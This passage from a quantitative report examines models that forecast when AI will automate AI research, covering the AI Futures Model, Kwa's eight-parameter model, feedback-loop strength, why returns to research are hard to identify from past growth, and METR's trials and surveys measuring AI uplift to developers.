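With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. Under the equation above, each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, so the loop strength is about 0.8. But the uncertainty is large, and successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shrink at least as fast as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. Each doubling in that model took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which implies a loop strength of about 2.

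The evidence for m is thin. Nobody has tracked AI's research taste over time, so the modellers estimated m from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human performance on other measures. The formula also implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would be about 50 times as good at getting value from experiments, which can't be checked because it is far outside the human range.

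Takeoff can be fast here even with a loop strength below 1, because compute keeps growing. The median simulation takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own estimate is about two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. They expect faster progress than their model predicts, partly because it leaves out the loops through chips and the wider economy, and partly because projects with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

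### Two decades from one assumption

The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 working years. The automated coder is then about 18 doublings away.

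| Each doubling takes | Time to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.2 years |
| The same time | 6.8 years |
| 5% more time than the last | 10.5 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 17 years |

Over one or two doublings, these four cases look almost the same. Their differences compound over 18.

The parameter describes how effective compute translates into longer horizons, whether humans or AIs do the research, so it doesn't measure the strength of feedback. Kokotajlo prefers doublings that get easier because he expects the horizon to become infinite eventually. In December 2025 he reported that switching to doublings of constant difficulty would move his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Constant difficulty combined with the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models gave 2030.

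Forecasters also disagree about the required horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median requirement in April 2026 was one year at 80% success, while Lifland's was 125 years. The two figures are seven doublings apart, but replacing Kokotajlo's with Lifland's moved the date only from October 2028 to December 2029. Those doublings took an average of two months each, compared with a present doubling time of 4.5 months in that run. When doublings speed up that much, even a large disagreement about the required horizon has little effect on the date. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same disagreement would move the date by more than two and a half years.

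### A model with eight parameters

Kwa, the first author of METR's original time horizon paper, thinks the horizon is too poorly defined to settle how its doublings will change. He spent about 15 hours building a model that doesn't use it. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it doesn't separate research taste from coding. With A for algorithmic efficiency, C for compute and L for human labour, software improves according to

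dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β).

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute. As a function of the logarithm of effective compute, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The parameter v sets how quickly f rises. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 16 times as much when 1/v is 2.8.

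Labour and compute follow paths set outside the model. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then twofold a year, with the growth rate slowly declining after that.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and that effective compute doesn't get steadily better at lengthening horizons. These assumptions delay 99% automation, but the median simulation still reaches it in 2032, and in most simulations research output grows between 300- and 3,000-fold by 2035. The date of 99% automation is most sensitive to β, the growing difficulty of improvements, and to v. It falls after 2036 only if both are unfavourable.

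METR quotes Kwa's view that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Agreement between the models can't support a claim this strong, because Kwa's model is not an independent check on the others. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. His model does show that a 2032 date doesn't require superhuman taste or full automation.

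The table compares all five models.

| Model | Supplied from outside | Loops included | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Workforce, general productivity | Software, chips, economy | All cognitive tasks by 2040 (best guess) or 2045 (median) |
| GATE (2025) | Workforce, compute needed for full automation | Economy, which pays for chips and software research | Most tasks within two decades |
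| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Fixed compute, date of full automation | Software | About 60% chance of over three years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Compute and staff of the leading project | Software, through coding and taste | Automated coder in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or late 2030 (Lifland) |
| Kwa's model (February 2026) | Compute and human labour | Software, through automated tasks | 99% of AI research tasks in 2032 |

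The dates refer to different milestones. An automated coder needs only one of the skills that AI research requires, and AI research is only one part of cognitive work.

### How much the loop contributes

Kwa's equation is simple enough to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of outside inputs. The breakdown below is calculated from his equation using values near the middle of his ranges, but he did not publish it himself. It uses α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.65, 1/v = 2.8 and f = 0.4, with labour doubling every year, compute growing 2.6-fold and software 5-fold.

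Research output is the part of the equation before A^(1−β). Its logarithm rises each year by

α × g_L + ζ × g_C + α × v × f × (g_C + g_A),

where each g is the yearly rise in the natural logarithm of labour, compute or algorithmic efficiency. The first two terms come from outside. The last is automation, which frees people to concentrate on fewer tasks.

| Source of growth | Yearly addition to the log of research output |
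|---|---|
| More researchers | 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 |
| More compute | 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.67 |
| More automation | 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.4 × 2.56 = 0.07 |

Outside inputs add about 0.81 a year, eleven times as much as automation. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, automation's contribution would rise towards 0.18 as f approached 1. Research output would then grow 2.7-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold from outside inputs alone.

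The loop contributes so little because α is small. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. That factor of 100 is raised to the power of 0.2, so it multiplies research output by only 2.5, and AI had already provided part of that gain at the start.

Research output also grows too slowly to keep software growing fivefold a year. Because improvements get harder to find, that pace requires the log of research output to rise by β × g_A, or about 1.05 a year. The total rise is 0.88 a year at the start and could reach 0.99. Software growth therefore slows, even while AI's contribution increases. This agrees with Kwa's simulations, in which software improves very fast but less than exponentially. The loop strength is about 0.04 when f is 0.4 and approaches 0.11 as f nears 1.

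The feedback loop also has a small effect on the forecast date. Stepping the equation forward from January 2026 along Kwa's paths for labour and compute gives 99% automation in about September 2032. If AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level, the date would be about May 2033, so the loop brings the date forward by roughly eight months out of seven years. The forecast depends mostly on the growth of compute and labour, as in a trend model.

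The feedback loop matters more when outside inputs slow down. On Kwa's paths, those inputs add only about 0.50 a year by 2030. Automation's share of the total rises, though its own contribution also falls somewhat because AI capabilities grow more slowly when compute does.

The feedback loop would matter far more if AI improved research in some way other than freeing human labour. In the AI Futures Model, AI can also improve research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment. Lifland's median settings give the taste loop a strength of about 0.8, seven times the maximum for Kwa's loop with the values above. The two models give similar dates for automating research but disagree about what follows, and the disagreement depends mainly on research taste, which nobody has measured well.

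### Old forecasts and later revisions

Some inputs to Davidson's model have since proved far too low. The original interactive version assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but by early 2025, Epoch AI's estimates implied about twelvefold growth a year. Using the faster growth rate moves the model's forecast of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

The starting point matters just as much. If AI in late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, full automation would need about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. This change alone moves the forecast date to 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. The 2.5% figure is a judgement based on limited evidence, and anything from 1% to 10% is plausible. The forecast moved by about 12 years without any change to the feedback loops.

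The AI Futures Project's revisions are a better test of the feedback loops themselves. For *AI 2027*, the group also forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* based this date on METR's time horizon and also required the AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. With median settings, the model gave January 2027 if horizon doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, 3 to 5 years later.

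Lifland and his colleagues divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change from the *AI 2027* model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the project's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other parameters | About 1 year |

Most of the delay came from better modelling, and little came from new evidence. About 0.6 years, included in the last row, came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted.

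The two-year correction in the first row concerned the feedback loop. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would progress twice as fast forever. It also gave AI too much influence in the years before full automation, partly because of a programming error. Adding feedback therefore made the *AI 2027* forecast earlier for reasons its authors later rejected.

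In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years. The grading covered the early part of the scenario, before AI was supposed to have much effect on research, so it provides little evidence about the feedback loop.

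The dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave 2029 for an automated coder in December 2025, and June 2028 with his April 2026 settings. The AI Futures Project lists a present doubling time of 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland, who gives more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend. Changing only this setting moves Kokotajlo's date by four months. The two disagree about which years to extrapolate from, a familiar question in trend forecasting.

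### What forecasters expect from automation

Some forecasters have estimated the strength of the feedback without a simulation. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The respondents were 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on general questions.

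The exact question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To compare an older model with a newer one, forecasters had to consider how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model if a team had about three months to adapt them.

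A positive outcome requires effective compute to grow as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which is about three million-fold if it grew twelvefold a year. In the calculation from Kwa's equation, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, or about 170-fold in two years. In the updated version of Davidson's model, it grows about ten billion-fold during 2028 and 2029, which would be enough but might come after the deadline.

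The median probability was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much and expected the largest gains in post-training.

METR also asked both groups for their estimates if AI reached certain milestones. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled, but the AI forecasters' hardly moved, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level or doubted that it would be enough. Assuming that AI would beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's estimate, since many already expected this by 2027.

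The groups disagreed under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The AI forecasters then considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They disagreed even more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the AI forecasters' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast.

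The survey had 18 participants, so these medians could easily change in a larger one, and METR found signs that people had interpreted the questions differently. But the results suggest that evidence of AI doing research well would not be enough to determine how much progress would speed up.

Later forecasts also imply a long wait between AI's early successes and its full effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. But their median dates for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, were 2050 and 2047. The gaps between comparable steps are much shorter in the five models. In Davidson's model, AI goes from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under four years.

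### Accuracy and range

So far, there is little sign that including feedback loops has made forecasts more accurate. Faster growth in inputs explains much of the change in Davidson's date. The *AI 2027* forecast was too early partly because its loop was too strong. Kwa's date barely depends on the loop.

This is not strong evidence against the loops, because most of their predicted effect is still to come. METR reports that Kwa thinks his model probably can't be tested on past data, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. A test on earlier years would check only the growth of compute and labour, which a trend line can also describe.

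After adjusting the AI Futures Model's results for what the model might have missed, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. This range is wider and more believable than the two-year interval of METR's original horizon extrapolation, which did not allow for any change in the trend.

Much of the forecast's width comes from uncertainty about how horizons lengthen with effective compute and how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and feedback is not the main source. Trend forecasters have to estimate both of these too. The feedback loops add most of their uncertainty later, between automated coding and superintelligence, where the AI Futures Model's simulations range from a takeoff of months to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out until more compute arrives.

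Forecasters can also use a model with feedback loops to answer questions they can't answer with a trend line, such as how much a slowdown in chip supply would matter if AI were doing most of the research. The answer is only as accurate as the model's parameters, which better measurements could improve before the feedback becomes strong. If good measurements of AI's uplift to coding existed for every six months of the past few years, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate those than the time horizon.

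## What past growth can identify

Feedback models depend on how much extra research effort speeds up progress and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forecasters usually estimate both from historical series of research inputs and algorithmic efficiency. More accurate series would help only up to a point, because very different values can produce exactly the same history.

Economists call this a failure of identification. Data identify a parameter if only one value of it could have produced them. A café receipt that shows only the total for three coffees and two cakes doesn't identify the price of either. More receipts with the same proportion of coffees to cakes wouldn't help, but one with a different proportion would.

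### One ratio from two growth rates

The Jones law gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as

g_A = θ × R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort and θ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time shows how this growth rate changes:

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A.

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort pushes growth up, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements pulls it down. If efficiency grows steadily, the left side is zero, so the two effects cancel and

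g_A / g_R = λ / β = r.

The growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency are therefore enough to estimate the returns to research, r. If both have tripled every year, r is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use in their rough calibration. But any two equal exponents would have produced this growth. The table compares two such pairs, which fit the same past growth but imply different outcomes when research effort changes.

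| | λ = β = 0.3 | λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth while effort triples every year | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Immediate speed-up if effort suddenly rises tenfold | 2 times | 10 times |
| Efficiency gain over three years if effort stops growing | 9.9-fold | 4.3-fold |

A forecaster who knows only r can't predict the size of the one-off speed-up from automation, because that depends on λ alone. Earlier separate estimates of the exponents, mostly from patents and national data, vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing ideas, which is 1 − β. At the low end of the second range, improvements get much harder to find as ideas accumulate, and at the high end they get easier.

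### AI's help while it was small

Even a perfect estimate of r would not give the strength of the feedback loop. Loop strength is r × k, so the data would also have to reveal k, the response of research effort to better algorithms. Historical series usually count only people or chips, so they leave out any effort that AI contributed. With steady growth, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of the counted inputs then gives

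r / (1 − r × k)

instead of r. If the result is 1, r could be 1 with no help from AI, or r could be 0.8 with a k of 0.25. The loop strength is 0 in one case and 0.2 in the other.

For most of the past, k was probably close to zero, so past data contain almost no information about how quickly it rises as AI improves. This is why Kwa, in his note for METR, writes that testing his model on data from before 2026 "is likely not feasible because automation was minimal before 2025".

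Kwa's equations imply that AI's help with research would have contributed little to past growth. If AI can do 1% of research tasks and effective compute then grows 13-fold in a year, AI's share of tasks rises to about 5% at the fast end of Kwa's range for automation and about 2% at the slow end. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, the help from AI raises research output by 0.9% in the fast case and 0.2% in the slow one, while more researchers and chips raise it by more than 120%.

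Nobody could detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points in such data. Yet if effective compute kept growing at that pace, AI could do 99% of research tasks after about five years in the fast case and fifteen in the slow one.

### Two curves that part late

It is similarly hard to tell steady growth from accelerating growth in a short series. Imagine two paths for algorithmic efficiency that both start at 1. One grows at a constant log rate of 1.10 a year, which means that it triples every year. The other starts at the same rate, but the rate itself rises by 3% a year. After t years, the natural logarithm of its efficiency is

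1.10 × (e^(0.03t) − 1) / 0.03.

| Years | Constant rate | Rising rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 245 | 378 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 370,000 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 15 million | 1.1 billion | 77 |

A factor of 1.5 after five years is far smaller than the measurement error. Over five years, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 95% interval for pre-training progress spans total gains from 18-fold to 10,000-fold.

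The curves are even harder to distinguish in practice, because nobody knows the starting rate. A forecaster with five years of data from the accelerating path could fit a constant rate of 1.19, and the fitted line would stay within 12% of the true values over those five years. By year fifteen, it would be too low by a factor of 21.

Even if a forecaster detected the 3% rise, its cause would still be unclear. In the Jones law with λ and β both equal to 1, a feedback loop with a strength of 1.03 would produce about that much acceleration at first, with all outside inputs fixed. Research effort that grew 3.1-fold a year instead of threefold would do the same, with no help from AI.

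### Inputs that rise together

A longer series doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the Jones law, examined the United States economy from 1948 to 2014. It measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. That measure had a correlation of 0.974 with the number of researchers.

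When two series are that similar, most of the data can't help separate their effects. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the series. The 67 years of data therefore separate λ from β about as well as three years of uncorrelated data would. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of about 2.5. Their estimate of the ratio λ/β was much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if they assumed λ was positive.

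The data didn't support even that assumption very well. A statistical test failed to rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. This is only weak evidence that there was no effect, since noise in the data can hide a real one. Still, nearly seven decades of American data aren't enough to clearly reject an exogenous trend.

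The same problem is probably worse for AI. Staff numbers at leading laboratories and the stock of AI chips have both grown two- to threefold a year or somewhat faster. Anything else that improved steadily over the same years, such as shared code or general programming tools, would also correlate with both. The data series are also short. The Jones law has three parameters, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency, even if all are exact.

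Computer chess is a more favourable case. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a public record of its playing strength and the number of test games its developers ran each day. Erdil and colleagues converted playing strength into 255 measurements of efficiency, meaning how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. They used the number of completed tests to measure research effort. This number didn't track efficiency closely, so they could estimate the exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors below 0.1.

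This time the test rejected a λ of zero (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one that included research effort and one with only an exogenous trend. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the model with effort. They call this only a slight advantage, but it is evidence from a software field that research inputs affect the pace of progress.

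The estimate of r for chess was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. Efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second would have given an r of 2.4. But with an r of 0.825, 23% annual growth in tests would eventually support efficiency growth of only 19% a year. If the fitted model is right, most of the observed growth was temporary. Part of it was a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

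### What to measure, and what caused what

Both sides of the ratio depend on choices about measurement. Algorithmic efficiency and total factor productivity are both calculated as residuals, so any mistake in measuring the other causes of growth changes them. Erdil and colleagues report that one set of official figures gives Chinese productivity growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while a well-known international database puts it near zero, mainly because it uses a higher estimate of China's output in 1978.

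For AI, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives an r of 1 if research effort also triples. If the gain is tenfold, as Epoch AI's more recent estimate for software as a whole suggests, the same growth in effort gives an r of 2.1.

Research effort is also hard to define. To explain progress in chess programs, a researcher might count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting it gives a lower r. Spending figures can overstate growth in research effort, because a rush of money can raise salaries without adding as much research.

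Sometimes there is no sensible way to count the research behind an improvement. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to include the falling price of light in a study of research productivity. Bloom's team gave up because cheaper light came from research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up all that research.

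Research effort and AI progress also affect each other. When AI becomes more capable, investors provide more money, and companies hire more researchers and buy more chips. Research effort and efficiency then rise together even if the extra effort achieves little. If companies instead spent more whenever progress stalled, their spending would look less effective than it was.

Economists usually deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. In computer chess, for example, a sudden donation of computers would work if the decision to donate didn't depend on how well the engine Stockfish was doing. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrument with enough data. They warn that correcting for the problem could overturn their finding that effort matters in chess.

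### Estimates for software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had much less data. They measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject, and output by a single average rate of efficiency growth.

| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
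| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The reinforcement learning figure measures how little training experience an AI needs to learn a task, not how little compute it needs. Logic solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as how to divide a limited budget.

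One growth rate can't determine the parameters of the Jones law, so Erdil and colleagues combined it with prior assumptions about which values were plausible. The assumptions were loose, with a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and the data narrowed that range considerably. But the results still depend on the assumptions, and a single observation can't show whether the Jones law fits the field.

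The only interval entirely above 1 is the one for logic solvers, and it rests on the weakest data. Nobody had measured how often the solvers doubled in efficiency, so Erdil and colleagues estimated it from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware had doubled every two years.

### From software to AI research

Eth and Davidson's essay *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) builds on these results. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This matches the Jones law when λ is 1, because A^β then grows in proportion to that total.

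The essay gives the most weight to computer vision among the five fields because that field is closest to current AI. It also roughly estimates r for algorithms in general. Their median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate rests on questionable assumptions.

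They then adjust for what these measures leave out. Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which could as much as double r. AI also gains new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture, which could plausibly double r again. After both adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

A software loop has to work without more chips, but every historical estimate comes from a period when compute was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, r = 1, is well inside that range. They lower the range through three adjustments that are largely judgement, and each could change r by around a factor of two. That is more than enough to move the estimate for computer vision to the other side of 1.

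Most of the estimates also measure how much less compute it takes to train AI, but running more AI researchers on the same chips requires reducing the compute needed to run each one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. A full estimate would include both training and running efficiency.

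*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to measure more directly how efficiently models run. It uses the prices of openly available models to estimate how much less compute they need over time to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After an adjustment for better hardware, this efficiency has grown at a log rate of 1.17 a year. Because this estimate relies on a few models over a short period, the paper combines it with three estimates from training to get 0.92. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown at a log rate of 0.85 to 0.88 a year. Dividing the combined estimate by staff growth gives an r just above 1, while using only the estimate from running models gives 1.3 to 1.4.

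### The precedent of learning curves

Energy economists have run into the same identification problem. In many industries, a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Climate and energy models adopted these curves to make technological progress endogenous, so that solar power, for example, gets cheaper because more panels are built rather than on a schedule. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that this is risky because a fitted learning rate also includes progress from outside causes.

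In a made-up example, the total number of solar panels ever produced grows at a log rate of 0.30 a year, and their cost falls at a log rate of 0.09 a year. Experience in making panels accounts for 0.03 of that fall. The other 0.06 comes from outside advances, such as better silicon developed for computer chips.

A fitted learning curve attributes the whole fall in panel costs to production and predicts that costs will drop 19% with each doubling of production, when the true effect of a doubling is only 7%. The curve would fit past costs perfectly but overestimate how much government subsidies would reduce future costs. Lower prices also increase sales, so costs and production would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from making panels.

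Estimates of r have the same form as learning curves, with research effort in place of production. Forethought cites learning curves as evidence that each doubling of total research effort brings a fixed number of software doublings. It adds that research spending on solar panels and transistors also grew exponentially, which makes it hard to separate the effects of production experience from those of research.

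If outside causes raise the productivity of researchers, θ, at a rate h, dividing the growth rates gives

g_A / g_R = r + h / (β × g_R).

Suppose efficiency and effort both grow at a log rate of 1.10 and β is 1. If an outside trend contributes h = 0.33 to the growth rate of efficiency, the true r is only 0.7, even though the ratio of the two growth rates is 1. Growth in compute might be such a trend, since some algorithms become useful only in larger training runs. A software loop with a fixed number of chips would lose that contribution, so an estimate from past growth would put the loop at the threshold of r = 1 when it was well below it.

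An outside shock can separate the causes. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) treats the Second World War as a natural experiment, because war can raise orders for weapons whether or not they have become cheaper to make. A comparable event for AI might be a sudden cut in chip supply for political reasons, provided it didn't affect research in other ways.

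### Counting experiments as research effort

Researchers can also treat compute as part of research effort instead of as an outside cause. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in effort by averaging the growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighting each input by its share of research spending. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will spend on each input until another dollar brings the same progress whichever input it buys, so an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by one per cent. If laboratories misjudge what they need, the shares reflect what they believe they need.

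Counting experimental compute as part of research effort can greatly change r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In computer vision, efficiency grew at a log rate of 0.92 a year and the number of authors at about 0.64, which gives an r of 1.45 if effort is measured by authors alone. If experimental compute grew 4.4-fold a year, as fast as training compute for AI models of all kinds, and had two thirds of the weight in research effort, then effort grew at a log rate of 1.20 a year and r would be 0.77.

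The software loop would weaken further, because research labour has only the remaining third of the weight. If AI labour grew in step with efficiency, the loop strength would be about 0.26.

The chess estimate already includes experiments, since each test of Stockfish is one. It is also the lowest of the software estimates, but one field isn't enough evidence to conclude that including experiments is the reason.

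Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experiments at today's leading laboratories have both grown about threefold a year, so any weighting of the two gives the same growth in effort. If algorithmic efficiency has also tripled every year, r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, and assume that it was a small part of the total until recently.

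That assumption may already be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the amount of this compute grew as fast as its share, it grew at a log rate of about 9 a year. Even if it made up just 5% of research spending, it would raise the growth rate of research effort from 1.10 to about 1.5.

Dividing efficiency growth of 1.10 by 1.5 would wrongly give an r of about 0.7, because the formula requires steady growth and efficiency would need time to catch up after such a surge in effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold if AI pushes progress off its steady path, so the simplest way to estimate r from past growth would stop working just as AI's contribution became large enough to measure.

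## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The strength of the software loop depends on how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Forecasters have rough estimates of the returns to research and of how much capability rises when algorithms improve, but nobody has directly measured the effect of capability on research effort. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

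Most studies measure uplift, the factor by which access to AI raises the output of a worker or a research team. Uplift compares having AI with having none, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much output rises when the AI gets slightly better. Even uplift is hard to define, because people use the word for several quantities.

### Speed, value and progress

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 36 of them on her usual work without AI and 4 using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. She builds the website only because AI makes it quick. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours, so AI has made her 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than 4 hours of her usual work, AI hasn't made her week more valuable.

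METR (2026) distinguishes uplift in speed from uplift in value. Uplift in speed is usually higher than uplift in value, because people shift towards tasks that AI does quickly. But it can be lower if AI makes valuable work possible that nobody could have done before.

Doubling the value each team member produces doesn't necessarily double the team's rate of progress, because experiments still need chips, people duplicate each other's work, and improvements get harder to find. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic expected that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than a doubling of headcount or individual productivity.

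### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each task to allow or forbid AI, so the two groups of tasks should be equally hard on average. METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result comes from tools that are now out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI the returning developers needed 18% less time, working about 1.2 times as fast, and the new developers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

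METR thinks the measured speed-up was probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

A trial can greatly underestimate how much AI speeds up work if developers leave out even a few of the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours with AI. Without AI, eight would take 2.2 hours each and the other two would take 20 hours each. If the developer submitted only the first eight, the measured speedup would be 1.1x, compared with 2.9x across all ten.

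METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers left tasks unfinished that they had to do without AI, and some found it hard to record their hours because they did other work while an agent was running. The design works worst when uplift is high, which is when a measurement would matter most. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more might refuse to take part.

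METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids the problem of refusal by using records of work people had already done with AI. It estimates that in January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff had time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, and the estimates leave out the rest of their work. METR's analyst treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and thinks the true gain was much lower.

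### What staff report

Surveys can cover a person's whole job, including work that nobody would agree to do without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

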